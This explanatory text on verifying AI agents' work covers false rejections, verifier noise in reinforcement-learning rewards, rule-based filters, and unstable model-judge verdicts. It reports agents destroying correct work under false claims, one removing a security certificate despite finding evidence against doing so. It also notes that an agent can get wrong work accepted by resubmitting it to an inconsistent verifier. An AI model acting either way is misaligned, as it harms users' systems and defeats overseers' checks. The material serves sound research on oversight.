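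A reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, caught only 56% of the errors but rejected one correct answer. Its objections led to 12 corrected answers and no new errors, for a final score of 64. The self-reviewer was far stricter than the models that checked their own answers about medical images, so self-review doesn't always err towards approval. Tanveer calls the study a pilot. Reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which could make a sound argument look incomplete and may have contributed to the false rejections.

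In mathematics, the solver may be able to check whether an objection is right. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested agents that couldn't check. In each of 365 tasks, the agent started with correct work or completed it, then received a false claim that the work had caused a later problem. The files supported the work, but the facts needed to settle the matter were in systems the agent couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

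Of fourteen models run in Claude Code, the worst one damaged correct work in 60.06% of runs. In one case, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate for a mismatch. The agent found that no replacement was available and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. Stronger models often damaged existing work after finding the evidence that supported it.

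The false claims came from colleagues, project files or the agent's surroundings, not from a verifier that had misjudged the work, and Mao and colleagues designed the tasks to make those claims hard to resist. The 60% is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary false rejection does harm. But an agent in the Thursday case is in a similar position. If it correctly cancels the client call and the verifier objects that the user meant the team meeting, the calendar doesn't show which of them is right.

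When a task has only two readings, a revision usually means switching to the other one. In the mixed example, the verifier rejects 20 correct and 30 wrong results among the 200 ambiguous tasks. If the agent switched readings after every rejection, it would spoil 20 results and repair 30, raising accuracy from 50% to 55%. That calculation assumes that the agent can completely undo its first action, but even if it can restore a meeting, it can't unsend the apology.

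Some of a verifier's wrong objections are harmless. Andrade and colleagues describe a web agent that clicked on the first suitable option without searching. The verifier required a search, although the information was already on the screen. The extra search didn't spoil the result, and the researchers thought it made the agent's behaviour more robust.

### Wrong verdicts as training rewards

When verdicts serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, a wrong verdict can affect how the agent handles later tasks as well as the current result. If an accepted attempt earns 1 and a rejected attempt earns 0, correct work earns 1 − *r* on average and wrong work earns *a*. The difference, 1 − *r* − *a*, is the training signal that favors correct work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that random verifier errors scale the learning signal by exactly this factor. In the mixed example, the factor is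 0.85 for clear tasks and 0.1 for ambiguous ones, so the agent would learn about an eighth as much from an attempt at an ambiguous task as from an attempt at a clear one.

Random errors slow training, while systematic errors can change what the agent learns. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026) trained models on arithmetic with verifiers that made systematic errors. Systematic false rejects had much the same effect as random noise. Systematic false accepts could make performance level off too early or collapse, and the outcome depended on the pattern of errors rather than their overall rate.

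Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that false rejects can also do lasting damage. They trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. One judge, when set to be strict, rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers about capitals of former states among the 750 training questions. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

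To test whether those twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied the judge's verdicts at a more lenient setting and changed only the twelve. The trained model refused 5% of the new former-state capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. The loss barely showed in overall accuracy or the overall rate of "I don't know". By contrast, when a judge rewarded a wrong answer to one question, the model learned that answer, but little carried over to other questions.

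These results may differ from the arithmetic results because the model could abstain, which gave it a safe response to a whole class of questions. Neither study used ambiguous requests. If the pattern carries over to them, a verifier that always takes "clean up" to mean deleting incomplete rows could teach an agent to delete them for every user, and the agent would repeat the misreading on tasks that no verifier checks.

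Training methods that use several attempts per task offer less protection against verifier errors than they seem to. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt is rewarded according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If verifier errors were independent, many of them would cancel out in that average. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between errors within a group, based on 24,998 groups of eight attempts at mathematics problems by a small Qwen model. At that correlation, eight attempts average out errors only as well as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent ones.

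Some of this correlation may arise because all eight attempts faced the same problem, and problems differ in difficulty. Xin didn't separate this effect from errors caused by a shared answer format, such as a fraction that the verifier failed to recognise. The verifiers were also fixed programs, whereas a language model judge could make correlated errors for other reasons, including a shared misreading.

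The effect of a shared misreading on such a group depends on whether the attempts agree. If all eight use the wrong reading and pass, every attempt scores the average, so the verdicts make the misreading neither more nor less common. If six use the wrong reading and pass, while two use the right one and fail, the average is 0.75. The six score above it and the two below, so training makes the misreading more common.

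### Long tasks

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step and the errors are independent, it completes a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 0.1% per step, it does so 90% of the time.

Checking each step reduces these errors but introduces another kind. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong steps, and the agent fixes every wrong step the verifier rejects. At the 1% error rate, the chance of completing a hundred steps without an uncorrected error rises from 37% to 90%. But if the verifier also rejects 5% of correct steps, an agent that makes no mistakes will face about five false alarms in a hundred steps, and fewer than 1% of such runs will have none. If the agent gives in to objections, each false alarm may lead it to replace a correct step with a wrong one.

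Real errors are not independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which examined runs of 20 to 200 steps, found that one wrong step made the next about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Errors therefore cluster in some runs, and a given number of wrong steps spoils fewer runs than it would if errors were independent. If 5% of steps are wrong overall and each error makes the next step twelve times as likely to be wrong, about half of 20-step runs contain no error, compared with 36% if errors were independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independence as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It describes outcomes that are either fine or catastrophically off course, with no reliable way yet to predict which.

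*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) proposes controlling errors by dividing the work into very small steps, so that a model can focus on one at a time. This can make execution more reliable, but it doesn't correct the agent's mistake if it misread the request at the start.

Finding the first error also gets harder in longer runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy at locating the first error fell more on the longest runs than their accuracy at judging individual steps did. The models also marked some correct steps as wrong because they imagined constraints that weren't in the task.

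A developer must therefore decide how much work the verifier should judge at once. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested this with plans for customer service and other app-based tasks. They made pairs of plans that were identical except for one wrong action at the end, and asked six models to approve or reject them before any of the planned actions ran. They showed each model between one and eight actions at a time. For Llama-3.3-70B on the customer service plans, the results were:

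| Actions judged together | Wrong plans rejected | Correct plans rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 34.6 points |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 60.2 points |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.5 points |

All six models distinguished correct plans from wrong ones best when they judged one or two actions at a time. The verifier caught the most errors at eight actions, but it rejected almost everything at that size. Much of the problem was that it couldn't see the results of earlier actions in a batch that hadn't run yet. When the researchers supplied those results, the difference between its judgments of correct and wrong plans at eight actions rose from 3.5 to 49 points. The finding applies to plans awaiting approval, and a verifier that judges a finished run with all its results may not have the same difficulty.

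### When a check still helps

A check raises precision whenever the verifier is more likely to accept correct work than wrong work, but whether the check is worth having depends on what happens to rejected work. In the mixed example, the check on ambiguous tasks stops 30 wrong results and blocks 20 correct ones. If the blocked work is lost, the check is worthwhile only when a wrong result does at least two thirds as much harm as a correct one does good. Cancelling the wrong client call may well do that much harm, but choosing a poor file name probably doesn't.

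If a missing result counts as a failure, just as a wrong one does, checking a single attempt can only reduce success. In Iyengar's analysis of software repair tasks, an agent with one attempt solved 32.5% of the tasks without a verifier and 25.1% with one, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. With two attempts, a lenient verifier was better, and with four or more, a stricter one was.

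The clearest gains come when the verifier rarely rejects correct work and the agent can use its objections, as with the reviewer from another model family in Tanveer's study. It also helps if the verifier can gather its own evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives the verifier a workspace, tools for collecting evidence and reusable instructions for checking, without changing the underlying model. Across five benchmarks of long tasks, choosing among several attempts and revising the result beat a single run by 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Part of this gain comes from the extra attempts, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the evidence alone.

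Han's theory also suggests that new evidence helps more than repeating the same kind of check, since only a verifier with different blind spots can raise the ceiling. Suppose the verifier in the mixed example could read an earlier message that usually showed what the user meant, and this cut its false accept rate on ambiguous tasks from 70% to 20%. A single check would leave 3.5% of accepted work wrong. Doing better with the original verifier would take five checks in a row, which would reject 230 correct results instead of 56.

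## Rule-based filters

A rule-based filter is a fixed program that accepts, rejects or flags an agent's work without using a model. A second model may share the agent's misreading of "my Thursday meeting" because its training makes the same reading more likely. A filter has no such training, so it doesn't share the misreading for that reason. But it can only apply the conditions somebody wrote into it, and those may also be based on a misreading.

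### How a filter works

A rule-based filter checks a condition that a developer writes and a program can evaluate, such as "the calendar has exactly one event fewer than before". A filter that runs before an action uses the proposed action and the current state of the calendar, file or account. A filter that runs afterward uses the resulting state. The developer also decides what happens if the condition holds, if it fails, and if the program can't determine whether it holds. A failed condition usually blocks the action or rejects the work. In an undetermined case, the program might allow the action with a warning, stop it, or pass the case to a person or a stronger check (escalation).

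For the Thursday request, a rule that runs before any deletion could look like this:

```
before deleting an event:
    if the calendar cannot be read:  undecided, do not delete
    matches = events that fit the user's own words
    if there are no matches:         fail
    if there is exactly one match:   pass if the agent chose it, otherwise fail
    if there are several matches:    stop and ask the user which one
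```

The rule finds two matches for this request and stops, which prevents the wrong deletion however confident the agent is. It detects the ambiguity but doesn't resolve it, because the number of matches gives no reason to choose the client call over the team meeting. If the user doesn't reply, the task stays undone.

Most of the difficulty is in finding the events "that fit the user's own words". An agent normally deletes an event by sending the calendar an identifier, which matches exactly one event. A rule that reads only this command can't detect the ambiguity, because the agent has already chosen an event. The rule must search the calendar for what the user wrote, so something has to turn "my Thursday meeting" into a search. If the agent does this and searches for "team meeting, Thursday, 10:00", the search finds one event and the deletion goes ahead, even if the user's words fit several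 events.

A fixed translation avoids that problem but is crude. It might count a recurring lunch break as a match and ask for clarification when the user's meaning was obvious. It might also miss the client call because the title doesn't contain the word "meeting", find only the team meeting, and allow the wrong event to be deleted. It also ignores the rest of the conversation, so even if the user had just mentioned that the client had postponed, it would still stop to ask.

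### Checking an action before it happens

Code editing has a problem much like the calendar problem. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) specified the correct result of 640 edits to 224 Python files, then applied the edits in several formats. Some formats identify the place to change by line number or function name, while others quote the existing code. When a file had shifted by one line, edits by line number silently corrupted it in 99.1% of cases. Edits by function name changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time even when nothing had shifted, because some files contained two functions with the same name.

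Formats that quoted the code generally failed visibly. The program found no match and changed nothing, so an agent could try again. These formats still needed a rule for duplicate matches. About 2% of the edits ended up in the wrong place without an error message when the program took the first match, and none did when it refused every ambiguous match.

Althoubi combined these precautions in one procedure. It rejects an edit if the quoted passage is too short to identify a place, and applies the edit if exactly one passage matches. Otherwise, it accepts an approximate match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds that of the next-best match by at least 0.20. In 8,320 trials it made one silent error, but it also rejected many good edits. When files had changed in the meantime, 51% of single edits succeeded, compared with 98% for a program that accepted looser matches and silently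 misapplied about 2%. The lower success rate may be acceptable for an agent that can try again.

The paper also tests a filter for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The filter checks whether a command is well formed and whether the program it names exists. These two checks rejected no valid commands and caught half of the invalid ones. That share reflects how Althoubi built the test, in which a quarter of the invalid commands had broken syntax, a quarter named a nonexistent program, and the rest used options that the program doesn't have. Comparing options with each program's help text raised the share caught to 95.8%, but the filter then rejected 10.0% of valid commands because it had missed some real options in the help texts.

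When the filter abstained on one particularly unclear type of option, the false reject rate fell to 7.0% and detection stayed the same. However, none of the invalid commands contained an option of that type, so the test couldn't have shown a drop in detection. Speed is a clearer advantage, since checking a command took a median of 2.55 milliseconds and required no model call once the program had stored the help texts.

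All the invalid commands and displaced edits were artificial. The study's real model output was 42 commands and 9 edits, all valid, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents make these mistakes. Althoubi also says that the checks establish only whether an action can be carried out as written, not whether it is the right one. For example, a command to delete one existing event is valid even if it deletes the wrong meeting.

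### Checking what the action changed

A filter can settle some kinds of uncertainty without asking anyone if it can read a record that contains the answer. Suppose an agent tells a server to send a welcome message and the connection times out. The server may or may not have sent the message, so an agent that simply retries may send it twice. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, add a check before the retry that looks for the intended effect and returns true, false or unknown. If the result is true, the program reports success. If it is false, the program tries again, and if it is unknown, the program waits and checks again. Each retry carries the same key as the original request, so a server that supports such keys can ignore duplicates.

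The test used a simulator that injected faults into two office tasks, with 25 runs in each condition. At the highest fault level, an agent that retried immediately duplicated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. With the check, the rate was 20% on both. In a separate comparison on one task, a version that checked but never retried did at least as well as the full version, duplicating an action in about 20% of runs compared with 28%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking the record before acting.

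The study may also contain an example of a rule that leaves out part of the task. The agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. With the check in place, every run of this task counted as a success, even though 20% of the runs at the highest fault level had duplicated an action. Mansoor and colleagues' formal condition for the task tests the customer's status and activation time but not the number of messages, which may explain the mismatch.

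Other filters run after the task is over. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built checking programs for 33 desktop applications. The programs read databases, settings and saved files directly, with an average of about seven checks per task. Across 120 finished runs, the programs' verdicts matched those of human annotators on 113 runs, while a model judge's verdicts matched on 95.

The judge worked from the agent's record and selected screenshots, and could request more. Some errors were hard to spot on a screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring ones. Part of the gap therefore comes from the different evidence available to the judge and the programs, and a judge with access to the programs' databases might have done better. The judge and the programs used the same checklist for each task, which left little to interpret.

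A round of repairs raised the programs' agreement with the annotators on the same set of tasks from 85.2% to 94.1%. To find the faults, Wei and colleagues had an agent attempt 450 simple tasks and compared the programs' verdicts with those of a model evaluator. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was at fault in 76 of these. An automated procedure repaired 68 of the 76. A new set of checks, whether hand-written or generated, probably needs this kind of trial on real runs before anyone relies on it.

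The researchers also left 17 tasks out of the benchmark because code couldn't fully check them. In a drawing program, for example, a file may list an arrow and two boxes without establishing that the arrow visibly connects them. A test limited to tasks that code can check favours code, so the result of 113 out of 120 doesn't carry over to tasks with less definite goals.

### Letting a model write the rules

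Writing rules by hand takes time, and a new kind of task usually needs new rules. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had a model write the rules instead. The model receives examples of another model's answers, each labelled right or wrong, and writes small Python functions to tell them apart. It then reviews the answers that the functions misjudged and revises the code. After 20 rounds, the program keeps the best set of one to six functions, and this code is used to judge later answers.

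The researchers scored the functions by F1, a measure that penalises both false accepts and false rejects and has a maximum of 100. When GPT-5.4 wrote the functions for a test of multi-step tool use, the score rose from 30.1 for its first attempt to 85.1 for the final version. But the search had used those same labelled answers to choose the functions. On answers from a different model, GPT-5.4's final version scored 49.7, no better than its first attempt did on those answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final version did better, scoring 96.4 on the original answers and 74.3 on the new ones. Rules fitted to one agent's answers may therefore not work when a developer replaces that agent.

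The functions can also help while a model is still working. When GPT-4.1 could run them on a draft, its accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 34.7% to 51.7%. On three other tests, it rose by 1.6 to 6.6 percentage points. The functions came from labelled answers by GPT-4.1, so these gains may also be smaller on new material.

Code gives the verdict, but a model supplies some of its input. Before the functions run, a model extracts the fields they need, such as the final answer, and leaves blank any it can't extract reliably. For the Thursday request, a function might test whether the deleted event matches the requested one. A model would have to fill in the requested event, and if it entered "team meeting", the function would correctly find a match. The labels can also introduce a misreading. If the people who labelled the examples counted any cancelled Thursday meeting as correct,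 the search would look for code that does the same.

### A rule fixes one reading

A rule fixes the developer's reading of an ambiguous task in advance and applies it to every case. This is an advantage if the user meant the same thing, because the verdict doesn't depend on which reading a model happens to produce. If the user meant something else, the filter makes the same mistake every time the ambiguity arises.

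In SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a model repairs a problem in a software project, and fixed tests check the repair. OpenAI audited both benchmarks in 2026 and found tests that reject correct solutions. This can happen when a test requires something the task description leaves open. For example, the description might call for an error message when a date is missing, while the test checks for the exact words "No date given". A repair that prints "Missing date" follows the description but fails the test. A more specific description or a more tolerant test would fix this, but a better agent could pass only by guessing the wording.

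Mathematics has the strictest rules. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a small program checks every step and accepts a proof only if it establishes the exact formal statement. The program can't check whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, many of them open problems. Its contributors have corrected 291 statements that didn't match the intended problem.

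At least 83% of these faults were mistranslations of an accurate and explicit text, and at most 17% came from an unstated convention or a mistake in the source. The second figure may be too low, since it counts only the faults that someone noticed and fixed. A Lean expert who doesn't know the field can compare a translation with its source, but will find it harder to see that the source is incomplete.

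The source for Erdős problem 728 omitted conditions, and the formal statement was trivial as written. Problem 978 shows how this can happen. The original question was whether, for a polynomial *f* of degree *k*, *f*(*n*) is "(*k* − 2)-power-free" for infinitely many whole numbers *n*, meaning that no prime raised to the power *k* − 2 divides it. When *k* is 3, that power is 1, so *f*(*n*) must have no prime divisors at all, which leaves only 1 and −1. A polynomial of degree 3 takes those values only finitely often, so the answer is no and the problem is trivial.

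A mathematician would assume that Erdős didn't mean this case, but a proof checker uses the problem exactly as written. According to *Formal Conjectures*, several attempts to formalise the problem led to a new wording that requires *k* to be greater than 3, excludes powers of two, and rules out polynomials whose values are all divisible by the same prime power.

Automated provers help find such faults. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements in the collection, and people who inspect its results mostly find misstated problems rather than discoveries. As with the 700 Erdős problems, an unexpectedly easy success is a reason to reread the task, but in both projects people who knew the subject had to determine what the task should have been.

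### Combining rules with a model verifier

Rules reliably check facts that a program can look up, and models can interpret wording, so developers often use both. The order in which they run makes a large difference. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compares several arrangements for detecting hallucinated citations in scientific papers. Its benchmark contains 2,526 references, some genuine and others invented or altered in one of 14 ways. The rules come from bibtex-updater, a program that checks references against bibliographic databases and returns "verified", "hallucinated" or "uncertain".

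The table shows the results with GPT-5.1. The last two columns apply the measured rates to 1,000 references, of which 20 are bad, because Kim, Brendel and Reizinger consider a share of about 2% realistic for conference submissions.

| Arrangement | Bad references caught | Genuine references flagged | Flags per 1,000 | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 83.7% | 41.1% | 420 | 17 |
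| Rules alone | 82.0% | 5.1% | 66 | 16 |
| Rules first, model for uncertain cases | 97.4% | 3.9% | 58 | 19 |
| Model sees the rules' output | 84.3% | 14.4% | 158 | 17 |
| Model decides when to run the rules | 98.0% | 47.0% | 480 | 20 |

Someone has to examine every flag, since flagging a reference means accusing an author of citing something false. The model alone and the rules alone catch about the same number of bad references, but the model creates more than six times as much work. Bad references are so rare that the number of flags depends almost entirely on how often a method flags genuine ones. Among the models that worked without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged the smallest share of genuine references, 5.0%, but it caught fewer than half of the bad ones, and only about 16% of its flags would be correct.

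Running the rules first works well because they settle the clear cases and leave only the uncertain ones to the model, which can make up to five database searches. When the model decides when to run the rules, it catches slightly more but flags nearly half of all genuine references. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger attribute this to the model's tendency to flag a reference as soon as one search finds nothing. Each database lacks many genuine papers, so a single failed search is weak evidence. They suggest flagging a reference only if it is missing from several databases or contradicts a record.

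The results for the rules are an upper bound, because the same team developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. The rules alone count uncertain cases as genuine, while the combination counts as bad any case that neither stage can settle. The rules also can't have run identically in both arrangements, since a second stage that sees only uncertain cases can add flags but not remove any.

The ranking depends on what "hallucinated" means. Four of the 14 types are real works with wrong details, such as the wrong conference. If those are treated as ordinary mistakes, and flagging them counts as a false accusation, the rules alone rank above the combination. Conferences haven't agreed on a definition, and until they do, measurements can't settle which method is better.

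The rule for the Thursday request passes clear cases and sends the model those with several matches. In the citation study, the model could look for more evidence about an uncertain reference, but the calendar can't show which of two Thursday meetings the user meant. Unless the conversation contains a clue, the filter should send such ambiguous requests to the user instead.

Another risk of showing the model the rules' output is that the model accepts it without checking. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied this risk in security reviews of C and C++ functions. Each function had a vulnerable version and a repaired one, and the model also received notes from a program that analyses code without running it. In some trials, the researchers replaced true notes with false ones. A false assurance claimed that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm claimed that an existing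 check was missing. The model could disprove both kinds of false note by reading the function.

DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. False alarms didn't mislead it, and it correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions after a false alarm, compared with 67% after true notes. It disputed the false alarms in 80% of cases and the false assurances in 28%. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, after fixing their prediction. False assurances influenced six of them more than false alarms did, and lowered the detection rates of four by 13 to 19 percentage points.

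The model could usually find the error when asked to look for it. When a separate call asked the same DeepSeek model to check each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The researchers suggest that a claim that a check is missing prompts the model to look for it, while a claim that the check is present gives the model a reason to move on. Models in the citation study did trust one kind of alarm, the failed database search. This may be because models could read the function in the security reviews but had no record to read after a failed search.

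A third arrangement has the model judge first and see the notes afterwards. In one of Liu and Gao's preliminary comparisons, this order raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the notes were true, though true notes had made almost no difference when the model saw them from the start. The order offered little protection against false assurances, and Liu and Gao didn't repeat the test on new functions.

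Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified claims produced an initial gain of 18 points, but the gain on new functions was small and not statistically significant. A separate call to check each note worked better. The model then received the confirmed notes and a list of those that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, the DeepSeek model found 66% of vulnerabilities despite false assurances, up from 54% without the check. A second model's gain, from 78% to 84%, could have been due to chance. The method also doubles the number of calls.

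That remedy requires the code to check the notes against. A note that "the agent cancelled the requested meeting" can't be checked against the calendar in the same way. If a filter reports only that the agent deleted one Thursday event and changed nothing else, a model verifier may take this as an assurance and stop checking. If the report adds that two events fitted the request, the verifier has a reason to escalate a run that otherwise looks perfect.

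## Unstable verdicts, repeated judging and caching

Unlike a rule-based filter, a language model used as a verifier can give different verdicts on the same input. It may accept the cancellation of the 10:00 team meeting, then reject it when given the same request, calendar and record a minute later. An agent can therefore get wrong work accepted by resubmitting it. Developers can run the verifier several times and take the majority verdict, or store the first verdict and reuse it (verdict caching). Both methods make verdicts more consistent, but the verdicts can still be wrong.

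### How often verdicts change

The flip rate is how often a verdict changes when the same verifier judges the same input again, but researchers calculate it in different ways. Suppose a verifier judges one piece of work ten times, accepting it eight times and rejecting it twice. Counting the verdicts that differ from the most common one gives a flip rate of 20%. Comparing every pair of verdicts gives 36%, because the two verdicts differ in 16 of the 45 pairs.

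*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used the first method. Two small OpenAI models chose the better of two answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. The flip rate, which is the share of a judge's verdicts that differed from its most common verdict on the same task, averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. It varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight of the tasks, but its flip rate was above 20% on another eight. The highest rate for either model was 56%. Rates above 50% were possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

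Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The order of the answers also varied at random, so the inputs were not strictly identical, and some of the flips may come from a preference for whichever answer appeared first.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) kept the order fixed and used the second method. Four judges compared answers from ten models with those of a reference model, ten times each, on two benchmarks. The judges ran at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness.

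| Judge | Pairs of runs that disagree, Arena-Hard | Pairs of runs that disagree, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |

Most verdicts stayed the same across repeated runs. Gemini gave more than one verdict on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those comparisons about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed. Over a whole benchmark the changes nearly cancelled out, and no model went from beating the reference model to losing to it. The instability is therefore less of a concern for ranking models than for a user who relies on one verdict about a particular meeting.

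### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. A lower temperature makes the probabilities favour the highest score more strongly. A token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

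In Yagubyan's tests, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. Only a small part of the drop comes from running the judges just ten times per task at temperature 0, which slightly lowers the measured rate. An evenly split task would average about 38% with ten runs and 44% with fifty. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven of the 29 tasks.

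Some instability can remain because the scores themselves may vary slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, when rounding to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. Some models also send each token through only part of the network, and other requests in the batch can affect which part. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the verifier's reasoning may then change too.

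Ayyagari regards these causes as likely but measured only their effect. The experiment also didn't prevent the cloud platform from returning stored responses, so the true flip rates may be higher. Haiku's very low rate may partly come from stored responses rather than steadier judgment.

A low temperature can also hide ambiguity. Suppose a verifier assigns a 51% probability to "my Thursday meeting" meaning the team meeting and 49% to it meaning the client call. At temperature 1, its verdicts would split almost evenly, and anyone who ran it a few times would see that the phrase was ambiguous. At temperature 0, it would choose the team meeting nearly every time, even though the underlying probabilities were the same.

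### Close calls and missing context

Verdicts seem likely to change most on close calls, but Yagubyan's comparison of easy and hard tasks doesn't test this. A task counted as hard if its flip rate was at least 10%, so the definition guaranteed that the reported rate would be higher on hard tasks (23.6%) than on easy ones (2.9%).

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines difficulty independently of the judges' behaviour. Its test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, one model wrote all six, so they are closer in quality. The judge compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order.

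SAGE's main measure is the share of answer pairs for which a judge's verdict changes when the order of the answers is swapped, as when it picks whichever answer comes first both times. For Qwen3-4B at a temperature of 0.1, the share was 0.123 on the easy set and 0.379 on the hard set. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of thirteen judges, it was 0.072 and 0.250.

Judges were thus about three times as inconsistent on close calls, but this does not measure how often they change their verdicts on identical inputs. A judge that always prefers the first answer when two are close would fail this test even if it gave the same verdict every time it saw the same input. Raising Qwen3-4B's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 left its scores almost unchanged, at 0.127 and 0.379, so random sampling probably explains little of the inconsistency. In a separate check, Feng and colleagues asked for a verdict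 20 times on each of 800 pairs. They estimated that a single verdict matches the most common one at least 97% of the time.

A close call is also different from an ambiguous task. When two answers are equally good by a clear criterion, it hardly matters which one the judge picks. But an agent asked to cancel a Thursday meeting could cancel the wrong one, even if the verifier finds the two readings of the request equally likely.

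One of Ayyagari's benchmarks, MT-Bench, comes closer to testing the effect of missing information. Its conversations have two turns, but the judge received each turn separately, so it might have to score a response to "revise your previous answer" without access to that answer. Which of two models Gemini scored higher changed between runs in 7.5% of comparisons on second-turn questions, against 5.4% on first-turn questions. All four judges were less stable on the second turn. Second-turn questions differ in other ways too, so missing context may not explain the whole gap. The judges' preferences still usually stayed the same when context was missing, as one would expect if they fill a gap the same way each time.

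### Taking a majority of several verdicts

If verdicts vary at random, a developer can ask for several and take the majority. Let *p* be the chance that one verdict on a particular case is right. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least three out of five are right is:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

| Chance that one verdict is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
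|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 30% | 16% | 8% |

Majority voting over repeated verdicts raises accuracy on cases where the verifier tends to be right and lowers it on cases where it tends to be wrong. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy can miss the loss. Suppose a verifier judges 800 clear tasks with 90% accuracy and 200 ambiguous ones with 30% accuracy. With one verdict per task, it is right on 780 of the 1,000. With a majority vote of five, it is right on about 826, but the number it gets right among the ambiguous tasks falls from 60 to about 33.

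Yagubyan calculated how many votes a judge needs to reproduce its own majority verdict from 50 runs. A single verdict matched it 86.6% of the time on average, and it took 11 votes to reach 95%. On the less stable tasks, 15 votes were needed to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. Yagubyan describes verdicts that differ from the majority as incorrect, but the experiment had no independent record of which answer was better, so it measures the judge's consistency rather than its accuracy.

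Repeated verdicts from one model are far from independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested repeated votes on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which the worse answer may look attractive. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. They also measured the correlation between errors on the same pair, where 0 means the votes are independent and 1 means they are always either all correct or all wrong. The correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.664 and 0.706 for judges from another developer, MiniMax.

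With correlations that high, an accuracy of 46% means that the judge is almost always right on a little under half of the pairs and almost always wrong on the rest, rather than having a 46% chance on every pair. Adding more votes therefore changes the accuracy very little. When Yang and colleagues predicted the accuracy of these votes on LLMBar, the typical error was 7.8 percentage points if they treated the votes as independent and 0.8 points if they allowed for the correlation.

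Repeating the same question also doesn't test whether the verdict depends on its wording. Yagubyan wrote a second judging prompt with the same meaning as the first and compared the majority verdicts of 20 runs under each. The majority verdicts differed in 5 of 20 cases. A developer who used only one prompt might have seen a stable majority in some of these cases without learning that it depended on the wording.

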